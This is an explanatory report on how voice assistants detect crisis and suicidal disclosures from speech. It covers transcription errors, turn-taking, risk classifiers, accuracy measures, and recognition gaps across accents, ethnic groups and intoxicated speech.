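# Detecting a crisis from speech rather than text in AI assistants

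## How a voice assistant processes speech from a person in crisis

A voice assistant is an AI system that people talk to and that answers in speech, on a phone, a smart speaker or a telephone line. Some people tell these assistants that they want to die, have hurt themselves or cannot cope. Crisis detection means recognising such a disclosure and judging how serious it is, so that the assistant can change its response, for instance by asking directly about safety or offering a helpline number. This is harder with speech than with typed text because software has to work out the words and makes mistakes, but easier because a recording also carries vocal cues such as pitch, pace, pauses, slurring and sobbing.

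How much of this survives depends largely on the assistant's architecture, and two are common. A *transcript pipeline* (engineers say "cascade") turns speech into text with automatic speech recognition (ASR), passes only the text to a language model, and has a synthesiser read the reply aloud. A *speech-to-speech model* takes in audio and produces speech directly, without needing a transcript. ChatGPT has moved from the first to the second. According to IT Brief UK, its early voice tools chained separate models together, a later version used one audio model but waited for clear pauses, and GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, processes incoming and outgoing sound continuously.

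In an invented example, a woman says through tears, "I do not want to be here when the kids get home," pausing for two seconds after "here".

### The sentence in a transcript pipeline

The audio first reaches a voice activity detector, a small program that marks which parts contain speech. A word whispered between sobs may be too quiet for it to detect. The detector also measures silence, and a long enough silence suggests that the speaker has finished. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of pipelines built with two open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit Agents. Their default minimum silences are 0.2 and 0.55 seconds, so a two-second pause is far longer than either requires. Both frameworks then use a second program to estimate whether the turn is over. If that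 program also mistakes a pause for the end of the turn, the language model receives "I do not want to be here", starts to answer, and then receives "when the kids get home" as a new remark or an interruption. The second half contains the most urgent information in the sentence, a time.

The recogniser comes next, and it can replace, drop or add words. If it drops "not", the woman appears to want to be there when her children return. Recognisers also produce text that nobody said, which the technical literature calls hallucination. In an example from *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, added noise turned a patient's remark about an aching ankle into one that also mentioned blood in the stool and a diabetes drug. The language model usually has no way to detect the recogniser's uncertainty. Some older dialogue systems passed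 on several candidate wordings, according to *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. A pipeline that passes on a single transcript discards the alternatives.

The language model then receives a line of text. The text omits crying, and a pause becomes a full stop or disappears. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same loss in a call to a Chinese helpline. In the transcript, the caller reports having to move out of a school dormitory, which might be a complaint about housing. The researchers had a second model describe the voice in words, and its description mentions trembling and obvious sobbing. A pipeline can carry vocal cues if some component writes them down in this way, but an ordinary transcript omits them. Developers value the pipeline design because they can read the text at each stage. If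 the word "not" disappeared, they can find where by comparing the transcript with the recording.

### The sentence in a speech-to-speech model

In a speech-to-speech system, an encoder converts the sound into a sequence of numerical units, a model generates a reply as further units, and a decoder turns those into speech. Because the system doesn't have to transcribe the person's speech first, sobbing or a two-second pause can reach the model, though it may not affect the reply.

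Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, states the condition under which audio should help at all. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

I(*A*; *Y*) − I(*T*; *Y*),

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a quiz question the surplus is close to zero, because the words contain everything relevant. For sarcasm or emotion it is larger. Where it is close to zero, a speech model and a pipeline built around the same language model ought to give the same answers, wrong ones included. Ultravox, an open speech model, behaved in just this way. When it and its matching pipeline both misfiled a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript taking shape in the internal states of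 the models he examined, and showed that the models needed this text information to do their tasks. Ultravox is close to being a transcript pipeline with the transcript hidden inside. Another of the four models, Qwen2-Audio, diverged more, and all four predate GPT-Live. There is evidence on the other side as well: *AzeroS* (2026), which presents a speech model of that name, reports that most such models trailed pipelines on a general test of spoken questions but did better on a test where tone and emotion matter.

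A speech model can also detect a vocal cue without changing its response. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on requests that are harmless as text but not when the speaker's voice is taken into account, such as a person with slurred speech asking how to start a car and drive away. The leading models could usually name the cue when asked about it, and strong text models responded suitably when the cue was described in writing. Yet the speech models often answered the spoken request as if the voice were ordinary. Such a model might correctly report, if asked, that the woman is crying, but still reply as though she had spoken calmly.

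Failures of this sort are hard to trace. Xu and colleagues observe that when a model keeps the acoustic information, its internal decisions are harder to see. GPT-Live supplies a transcript, but in the system that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, it arrived separately from the spoken reply. The transcript may not match what the model acted on.

### Pauses and full-duplex speech

Across ten languages, the most common gap between one speaker's turn and the next is between zero and 200 milliseconds, according to research that Popoca Moran and colleagues cite, so designers want short waits. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a turn detector for Tamil telephone speech, explains that a fixed silence limit makes the assistant talk over people who are still thinking if it is too short, and delays every reply if it is too long. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures this trade-off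 in Turkish. The median pause inside a turn lasted 0.50 seconds, and a system that may interrupt no more than a tenth of such pauses has to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. Even with that wait, the system would interrupt the woman during her pause. Newer detectors also consider melody or wording, but "I do not want to be here" is a complete sentence, so its wording could still suggest that the turn is over.

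A *full-duplex* model takes in audio while it speaks, whereas a half-duplex system alternates between the two. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) distinguishes full-duplex models that use a dedicated mechanism to control when they start and stop speaking from those that generate the timing along with the speech. In GPT-Live, OpenAI removed the separate turn detector from the audio path. This eliminates the fixed threshold, but the model must still interpret silence. The person may have finished and expect a reply, may be struggling to go on and need more time, or may have lost consciousness and need an ambulance. These silences may sound alike in the first few seconds.

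Research on turn-taking has focused on distinguishing finished turns from hesitations. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), a French benchmark, tests pause handling by checking whether the model stays silent when the user pauses mid-turn. This is the right test for hesitant speakers, but a model would also pass it by staying silent after a user passed out mid-sentence.

*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested what prompts full-duplex models to speak. Seven model configurations heard synthetic monologues that differed in a single utterance. In one version the speaker announced an imminent dangerous act, and in another a neutral remark was followed by 1.5 seconds of silence. The announcement changed the rate at which models began to talk by at most 0.06 from the neutral rate, while the silence raised it from 0.10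 to 0.83 in PersonaPlex, one of the models. Even when ten seconds of silence followed the dangerous remark, giving the models time to respond, only 7% of PersonaPlex's replies and 4% of those from another model, Moshi, contained a warning. The study did not include GPT-Live, and the hazards came up in talk about everyday topics, not in disclosures of suicidal thoughts. Still, a model that behaves this way would answer the woman mainly because she had paused, not because of what she had said.

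A voice assistant can also misinterpret what a person says while it is talking. Listeners often say "ok" only to show that they are paying attention, but in the Spanish negotiation calls, an "ok" spoken over the assistant ended in a registered agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls. An assistant could similarly take a murmured "mm" during the question "Are you safe right now?" as a yes.

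### Where risk classifiers sit

Developers train the conversational model to respond carefully, and many add a *risk classifier*, a model that assigns a level of suicide or crisis risk to a person, message or call. The classifier can assess the user's words, the assistant's reply before it is spoken, or the whole conversation.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small classifier over active conversations and shows a banner with sources of human help when the classifier detects a possible sign of suicidal thoughts. It also flags fiction about suicide. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors that read only the assistant's replies, looking for behaviour that may raise the risk of psychological harm. Such detectors can catch a bad answer but cannot establish that the user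 is in danger.

Reading whole conversations helps because people seldom put everything into one message. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, describes a user who agreed on a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, therefore gave their classifier each new message with all the earlier turns. A second model checks flagged messages for metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events, and if it confirms the risk, the system gives the language model instructions for responding. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) extends the idea across separate conversations, using short notes on earlier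 warning signs.

These designs were developed around text. When the input is speech, a classifier that reads words needs a transcript, and a recognition error can mislead it even when the conversational model works from the audio. GPT-Live checks inputs and outputs as a conversation unfolds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). How well any such check works depends on the form in which it receives the input.

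### Measuring errors in words

The usual measure of a recogniser is the *word error rate* (WER). An evaluator lines up its output with a careful human transcript and counts substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*). With *N* words actually spoken,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

The example sentence, "I do not want to be here when the kids get home", has twelve words. If a recogniser returns "I do not want to be here when kids come back home", it has deleted "the", substituted "come" for "get" and inserted "back". Those three errors give a word error rate (WER) of 25%, but the meaning is intact. If the recogniser drops only "not", the WER is 8.3% and the meaning is reversed. Dropping only "the" also gives 8.3%, because WER counts every error equally, whatever its effect on meaning. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of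 a patient whose "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't".

Even in a good system, a low average error rate can hide a higher rate on the words that matter most. The pipelines in the Spanish calls had word error rates of 6.0% and 4.9%, but they got 13.0% and 12.6% of spoken sums of money wrong, and those were the most important words for a negotiation. All the recordings came from one speaker. In crisis speech, the critical words would be negations, times, quantities and verbs such as "took".

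### Measuring errors in classification

A classifier needs other measures. The table shows invented results for 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve a person at risk.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are at risk, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Most alarms are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because the 5% of people not at risk who are wrongly flagged number 495, while only 100 people are at risk. On a crisis line where 2,000 of 10,000 callers were at risk, the same classifier would flag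 1,800 of those at risk and 400 others, and its positive predictive value would rise to 82%.

In a study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot Ash and found suicidal or self-harm content in 6. An automated judge that the researchers used to audit the chatbot had flagged all 6, along with 5 other conversations. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 55%. The sensitivity is uncertain because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%).

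Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures a classifier's performance without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random at-risk person above a random person not at risk, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.9 would order 891,000 of them correctly. The AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not show how many false alarms a service would have to handle.

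### What there is to detect, and how anyone knows

All of these measures require knowing who was at risk, and how well this can be known differs greatly among the conditions that "crisis" covers. *Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. A plan or an intent to act goes further, and an attempt under way is already an emergency. Intoxication and physical injury can occur with or without any of these. General distress is the broadest condition, and much of it involves no danger to life.

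Intoxication is the easiest to verify, because a breath or blood test can confirm it. An examination can establish an injury. Hospital and ambulance records can confirm a suicide attempt afterwards, but only if the person reached care. There is no such test for suicidal ideation, plans or intent. Researchers depend on what people disclose, often in answer to structured questions such as those of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or on the judgment of someone who reads or listens. They also depend on disclosure or judgment to identify distress.

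Even expert raters disagree about risk. Areias and colleagues had licensed psychologists mark risk in simulated conversations. Their agreement was 0.79 on what kind of risk, if any, a conversation contained, but 0.60 on individual turns, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers counted a turn as risky if any one psychologist flagged it. A majority rule would have produced different labels and so a different sensitivity. In the helpline study by Chiba and colleagues, two senior experts sorted 154 calls into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis. A high score on these calls shows that a classifier agrees with the experts, but not that it can predict which callers later came to harm.

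*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes simulated users whom the designers assigned to one of four levels, from no risk to immediate risk. Simulation removes disagreement over the labels because the designers write each user's risk level into the script, but the labels then describe the script rather than a real person.

Other researchers check predictions against observed outcomes. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, included only studies that tracked suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, which is respectable by the usual standards, but the calculated positive predictive value was 0.1% for populations where these outcomes are rare. Predicting a later death is also a different task from recognising present danger. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019),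 in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide and set out to measure its sensitivity and predictive value. Outcomes are not always the better check, because if a counsellor helps a caller survive a dangerous night, a correct warning will be recorded as a false alarm.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study crisis detection by voice in several ways. Transcription tests compare a recogniser's output with the words actually spoken. Anyone can check the results, but an error count doesn't show whether the system missed a crisis. Other studies test the effect of errors by giving the same model accurate and faulty transcripts and comparing its decisions. Clinical voice studies record people whose condition clinicians have assessed and look for differences in acoustic features such as pitch or loudness. These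 recordings often come from interviews, where people may speak differently than they would alone at night. Helpline recordings capture real crises, usually labelled by a rater.

Researchers need controlled comparisons to find out what the voice adds. In these, a model judges the same words with and without the sound. Product tests show how a particular assistant responded to a prepared prompt on a particular date. Deployment records come from real users and can show how often a service raised an alarm and what followed, but they may not show the people the system missed unless someone also reviews the calls it did not flag.

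## Transcription tests across accents and ethnic groups

Researchers test whether a recogniser works equally well for everyone by playing it the same or closely comparable speech from different groups and calculating the word error rate (WER) for each. If the words match but the error rates differ, the difference must come from the voices or the recordings. An assistant may transcribe a disclosure correctly for one caller but pass a garbled version to the language model when another caller says the same thing.

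### Commercial recognisers in 2020 and 2022

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the audit that later studies usually start from. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The test used 2,141 short extracts from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's the least, at 45% and 23%. The WER was above 50%, which leaves a transcript close to useless, for 23% of the extracts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

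The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. Recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates what word is likely to come next. Unfamiliar words could not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words each group used. Sentence structure could not explain it either, because the Black speakers' sentences were easier for three public language models to predict. The researchers also compared 206 phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, which suggested that the problem lay in the acoustic models, probably because their training data included too few Black voices.

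The white speakers in this audit came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region could account for part of the difference. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by using only long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. They tested Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM systems in 2022. The mean WER was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicanx speakers. The pattern varied by company. IBM's system had a WER of 21% for both African American and Caucasian American speakers, but 35% for Chicanx speakers.

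With only four speakers per group, one unusual voice could shift these figures considerably. Scott and colleagues attribute much of the gap to particular vowels, as when a system writes "cot" for "caught". But the evidence for this explanation is thin, since only 6 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made for African American speakers coincided with that vowel feature.

### Nine newer recognisers

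Recognisers have improved greatly since then. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models on about 43,000 recordings. The models differ in how much they rely on knowledge of language. Wav2Vec2 turns sound into letters without a language model. Three versions of OpenAI's Whisper generate a transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and what they have already written. The other five pass encoded sound to a large language model trained on text. The researchers wanted to know whether this last design would favour speakers whose English resembles standard written English.

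The tests used two main collections of speech recordings. In Fair-Speech, from Meta, people in the United States read the same prompted sentences and report their ethnicity. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud and can report their accent. The fairness measure was the max/min ratio, which divides the word error rate (WER) of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. A ratio of 1 means all groups have the same error rate.

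Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with all nine models. The table shows four of the models and the difference in WER between Black and white speakers, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | White WER | Black WER | Difference (points) | Max/min ratio, all groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 3.13 |
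| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.03 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers of the nine models, 8.45%, but also one of the widest gaps between Black and white speakers, because its rate for white speakers is only 2.79%. Compared with Whisper-large-v3, it makes 70% fewer errors on white speakers and 18% fewer on Black speakers. For twelve-word sentences such as "I do not want to be here when the kids get home", these rates amount to about one error per sentence for Black speakers and one in every three sentences for white speakers.

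A model with a lower ratio can be the worse choice. Wav2Vec2 has the lowest ratio in the table because it transcribes every group badly. Granite-Speech-8B has a better ratio than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would make fewer errors with a Black caller. The ratio can also compare different groups in different models. It compares Black with white speakers for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but for Whisper-large-v3 it compares Black with Asian speakers, whose WER was 3.3%, and leaves out the 9.4% for white speakers. A service choosing a recogniser for people in crisis should therefore look first at the error rate of its worst-served group, and then at the gap between groups.

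The language-model design did not widen gaps between ethnic groups, though the researchers had feared it would. Accent gaps depended more on how strongly a model compressed the sound before passing it on. Among models of about two billion parameters, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B compresses least and had an accent ratio of 1.82, while Granite-Speech-2B compresses heavily and had a ratio of 3.30. Heavy compression may discard the fine detail that distinguishes accented sounds. But the models were also trained on different data, and the study could not separate the effect of training data from that of compression.

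### When a cheaper model looks better

Companies often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which removes some of its layers. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, pruned the part of a speech model that processes sound, retrained the connection to its language model, and tested the result on Fair-Speech. Removing two of 32 layers from the largest version lowered the overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, the only group with a statistically significant increase.

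After eight layers, the WER was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. Both rates had risen steeply, so the gap between them grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points even as the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92. Judged by the ratio alone, the results look slightly more equal, even though transcription was losing about half of Black speakers' words.

Further training with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, improved accuracy for every group but helped the best-served groups more. With no layers removed, it raised the ratio between Black and Asian speakers from 1.99 to 2.20.

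The hidden harm appeared only with the largest model and only on Fair-Speech. On English recordings from Common Voice, overall accuracy worsened from the first cut, so a developer would have noticed, and the ratio between Indian or South Asian and US accents stayed near 1.4. Each version was trained only once, so small changes such as the 0.9-point rise are somewhat uncertain.

### Invented text, accents and silence

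Whisper-large-v3 is usually more accurate than smaller Whisper models, but Ginjala and colleagues found that it was less accurate than two of them on Indian-accented English. Its word error rate was 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for Whisper-medium and 17.6% for Whisper-small. It substituted fewer wrong words than either smaller model, but its error rate was higher because it added words that weren't spoken. It added 9.62 words per 100 spoken, compared with 1.53 for Whisper-medium. On US accents, Whisper-large-v3 added less than 1 per 100.

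Of the 495 words the model added, 43% came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. Another 48% were mostly small grammatical words, and 9% changed the meaning. In one clip, the model transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Fluent replacements like this are harder to spot in a transcript than loops.

Whisper's design helps to explain this. It predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. When unfamiliar audio gives it little guidance, it can rely too heavily on those earlier words, and a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely. Wav2Vec2, which does not use its earlier output this way, almost never looped. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rarely looped either, even though it includes a language model, so a language model does not make loops inevitable.

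The 9.62% figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the WER on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5% because a few runaway transcripts contain so many of the errors. Most Indian-accented clips were probably transcribed reasonably well, and a small number very badly.

Ginjala and colleagues then damaged the recordings with background noise, echo, inserted silence and blanked-out sound, each at three strengths. The most severe blanking narrowed the gaps between ethnic groups because it made every group's transcripts poor. Noise could widen the gaps between accents. With moderate noise, the word error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones.

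Silence had the most extreme effect. The researchers inserted a silent stretch at a random point in each clip, equal to a quarter of the clip's length. In Whisper-small, the max/min ratio across accents rose from 3.23 to 15.0. The WER for African accents more than quadrupled, while the WER for Canadian accents barely changed. Whisper-small tends to fill silence with repeated phrases, and it apparently did so mainly for African accents. The reason is unclear, and that group had only 51 clips, so a few clips with repeated phrases could account for much of the increase.

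Longer silences did not make this worse. When the silence was half or three quarters of the clip's length, the ratio in Whisper-small was only about 1.1 times its original value. In Whisper-large-v3, the longest silence lowered the WER from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but raised it from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. So silence does not always harm the same people, and a developer cannot use tests on clean audio to predict whom it will harm. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B handled silence well.

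Other experiments confirm that Whisper can produce text when nobody is speaking. Whisper-large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, according to research summarised in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that invented text also appears when silence or other sounds accompany real speech, and that changing Whisper's settings helped only to a limited extent. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes an earlier test on more than 13,000 clips from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and the rate was higher for speakers who paused longer.

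None of these experiments used crisis calls, so applying their results to a caller in crisis is an inference. Someone who stops for several seconds in the middle of a disclosure gives the recogniser the kind of input that can trigger invented text, and the risk may depend on the caller's accent. The assistant could then receive a sentence that the caller never said, with nothing to mark it as invented. This is less likely in practice because a voice activity detector may remove the silence first, and because a real pause contains breathing and room noise, unlike the artificial silence in the experiment. The risk also depends on the recogniser, so a service would need to test its own system with pauses and its callers' accents.

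### Telephone audio and current voice products

Commercial voice products are harder to audit than downloadable models, partly because a speech-to-speech model may not act on its transcript. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether products from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed customer-service tasks in calls compressed to telephone quality. On retail tasks, changing the callers' accents from American to a more diverse set reduced the average success rate from 55% to 44%. xAI's product fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, while Google's hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

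Google's product was thus the least sensitive to accent, but OpenAI's still completed more tasks for accented callers. Relative and absolute performance compared in much the same way for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The callers were synthetic voices, which may imitate an accent poorly, and Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative. Every call had telephone compression, so the study can't isolate the effect of the telephone line.

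These products date from December 2025 to February 2026, before GPT-Live. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation systems that includes GPT-Live, found that WER was about the same for messages that software labelled mainly South Asian-accented and for the rest. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because only 25 of the 90 messages had that label, a reader had deliberately mixed the accents, and 16 of the 25 also had a fan running in the background.

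### Languages other than English

Differences between speakers also appear in other languages. In the Dutch recordings that Kolluri and colleagues tested, the WER for Belgian speakers was 1.1 to 1.3 times that for speakers from the Netherlands at every level of pruning. For Danish, they had too few labelled recordings to compare groups reliably.

*AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) compares recordings of native and non-native speakers reading the same sentences in Bemba and Nyanja, two languages of Zambia. It counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. One model's error rate in Bemba was 15.5% for native speakers and 18.7% for non-native speakers. In Nyanja the rates were 24.8% and 51.4%, which the researchers think were partly due to background noise. Accuracy for non-native speakers matters for crisis services because people often have to seek help in a second language.

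A recogniser can also fail almost completely on a variety close to one that it handles well. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a test in which Whisper Large had a WER of 89% on Jamaican Patois. The smaller Whisper Medium reached 30% after further training on Patois. Training on suitable recordings therefore helped far more than using a larger model, though 30% is still high for an emergency call. *TRIDENT* also cites research on dialect reversion, in which people under mental strain return to the dialect they grew up with. If callers in crisis do this, tests on their everyday English would underestimate the errors.

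Speech models that answer questions directly may be less sensitive to accent. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, with two or three regional accents in each language. The results varied little with accent but widely with language. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly and between 58% and 67% of the Chinese and Korean ones. The voices were again synthetic and unusually clear, which left little room for accent to cause errors. For 91% of the English clips, at least one of two speech recognisers made no transcription errors.

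### Read speech and real conversation

Most recordings in these tests are of people calmly reading aloud. Readers know their next word and seldom restart a sentence. Koenecke and colleagues did use interviews, but they chose extracts with good sound and no interruptions, and did not score filler words such as "um". A person in distress may whisper, sob, slur or break off, and tests on slurred and emotional speech need separate treatment.

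Even ordinary conversation is much harder to transcribe. *Decoding disparities* tested recognisers on unscripted talk between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general-purpose recogniser had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of the field. The same system had a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker when people talked quickly or over each other. That should happen less often when one person talks to an assistant, but it could affect a recorded helpline call, where a caller may disclose an overdose in an utterance as short as "I took them all".

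The difference in error rates between Black and white speakers appears in both read and spontaneous speech, and in both older and newer systems. Its size in real crisis calls is unknown, and the best current recognisers' low error rates on read sentences are not a safe basis for estimating it.

### How people react to being misheard

A speaker can try again after a recognition error. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects at four sites in the United States what they do when voice technology misunderstands them. 82.8% said they repeat themselves, and 49.8% said they stop using the technology. The share who said they stop ranged from 36.1% on the Gulf Coast to 80.0% among the mostly Native American participants in Tucson. The participants were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for these communities as a whole.

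Many participants knew that the systems were not designed for people who speak as they do, but still blamed themselves. One said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues had already found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Both studies concern everyday uses of voice technology. It is plausible that being misheard would hurt more when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, and that some people would not repeat the disclosure, but neither study tested this.

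Those who do try again often change how they speak. At the three sites where Liang and Wassink included these answer options, 72.9% of participants said they speak louder and 71.3% said they slow down. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. These adjustments may help the recogniser, but they alter loudness, pace and pitch. A system that analyses the voice for distress could then be assessing how someone talks to a machine that has just misunderstood them.

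## Transcription tests on slurred, intoxicated and emotional speech

A speech recogniser that transcribes someone's ordinary speech well may do worse when that person is drunk, whispering or in tears. Researchers can often test this by recording the same people in both states, which keeps accent, age and usual manner of speaking constant. They have done this for alcohol, whispering and acted emotion. For slurring from illness, they instead compare people whose speech is impaired to different degrees.

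### Drunk and sober recordings of the same people

The best-known collection of drunk speech is German. In *Alcohol Language Corpus*, Schiel, Heinrich and Barfüsser describe recording 162 men and women between 2007 and 2009. Each volunteer chose a blood alcohol level, drank enough beer or wine to reach it, waited 20 minutes and gave a blood sample. The recording started immediately and lasted no more than 15 minutes, so the measured level still applied. The volunteer returned sober at least two weeks later. Volunteers sat in a parked car and read out numbers, addresses and tongue twisters, gave commands to the car, described pictures and chatted with a member of staff. Twenty also came back for a second sober session, which lets researchers check how much a voice varies without alcohol.

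Zhang, Weninger and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Intoxicated Speech Recognition*, used 154 of these speakers to measure how alcohol affects transcription. They trained a recogniser on sober speech from 104 people and tested it on the other 50. Word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate (WER), was 51.5% for sober speech, 49.8% for people with up to 0.05% blood alcohol, a common legal limit for driving, and 47.9% for people above that. Accuracy fell much more on tongue twisters, from 89.7% sober to 76.4% across all drunk speakers, so the WER more than doubled. It fell by 6.5 percentage points on spoken commands and 4.0 on spontaneous speech.

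A disclosure to a voice assistant is spontaneous speech, so the loss of 4.0 points is a better guide than the result for tongue twisters. But this recogniser got about half of all words wrong even when people were sober, and its design is now obsolete. It also had an advantage on the tongue twisters, because all the speakers read the same prompts and its language model included the training speakers' sentences. Adding drunk speech to the training recordings raised accuracy to 50.0% for drunk speech and 52.9% for sober speech, though some of that gain may come from having more training data.

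### Why newer recognisers may cope better

*Towards Intoxicated Speech Recognition* is now mainly of historical interest because some later recognisers behave differently. *Machine learning-based detection of alcohol intoxication through speech analysis* (2025) compared four recognisers on 636 recordings of tongue twisters spoken sober or drunk. VOSK and Caesar-R generally did worse on the drunk recordings than on the sober ones, while Google Speech-to-Text and Whisper did better. Whisper was the most accurate of the four in both conditions.

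Zhang and colleagues explain the modest losses in accuracy on spoken commands by noting that drunk people sometimes speak slowly and over-clearly. This could make some drunk recordings easier to transcribe. It cannot be the whole explanation, because all four recognisers processed the same recordings and only two did worse on the drunk speech. Training data probably matters as well. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, which must have included a lot of unclear speech, while Zhang and colleagues trained their recogniser on 6,240 sober recordings.

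Newer recognisers may also write what a speaker meant to say. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a system built on Whisper, on slips of the tongue. WhisperX sometimes wrote the intended word instead of the slip, especially when the speaker had broken off mid-word. If evaluators compare a transcript with the printed tongue twister, these corrections count as accurate and hide the drunk speaker's mistakes. The transcripts in the Alcohol Language Corpus record what people said, so the same corrections would probably count as errors there.

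A recogniser can repair a tongue twister fairly safely because the words are fixed and often familiar, but a disclosure is much less predictable. If someone slurs the number of tablets they have taken, the recogniser might turn "sixty" into "sixteen".

### Detecting intoxication from the voice

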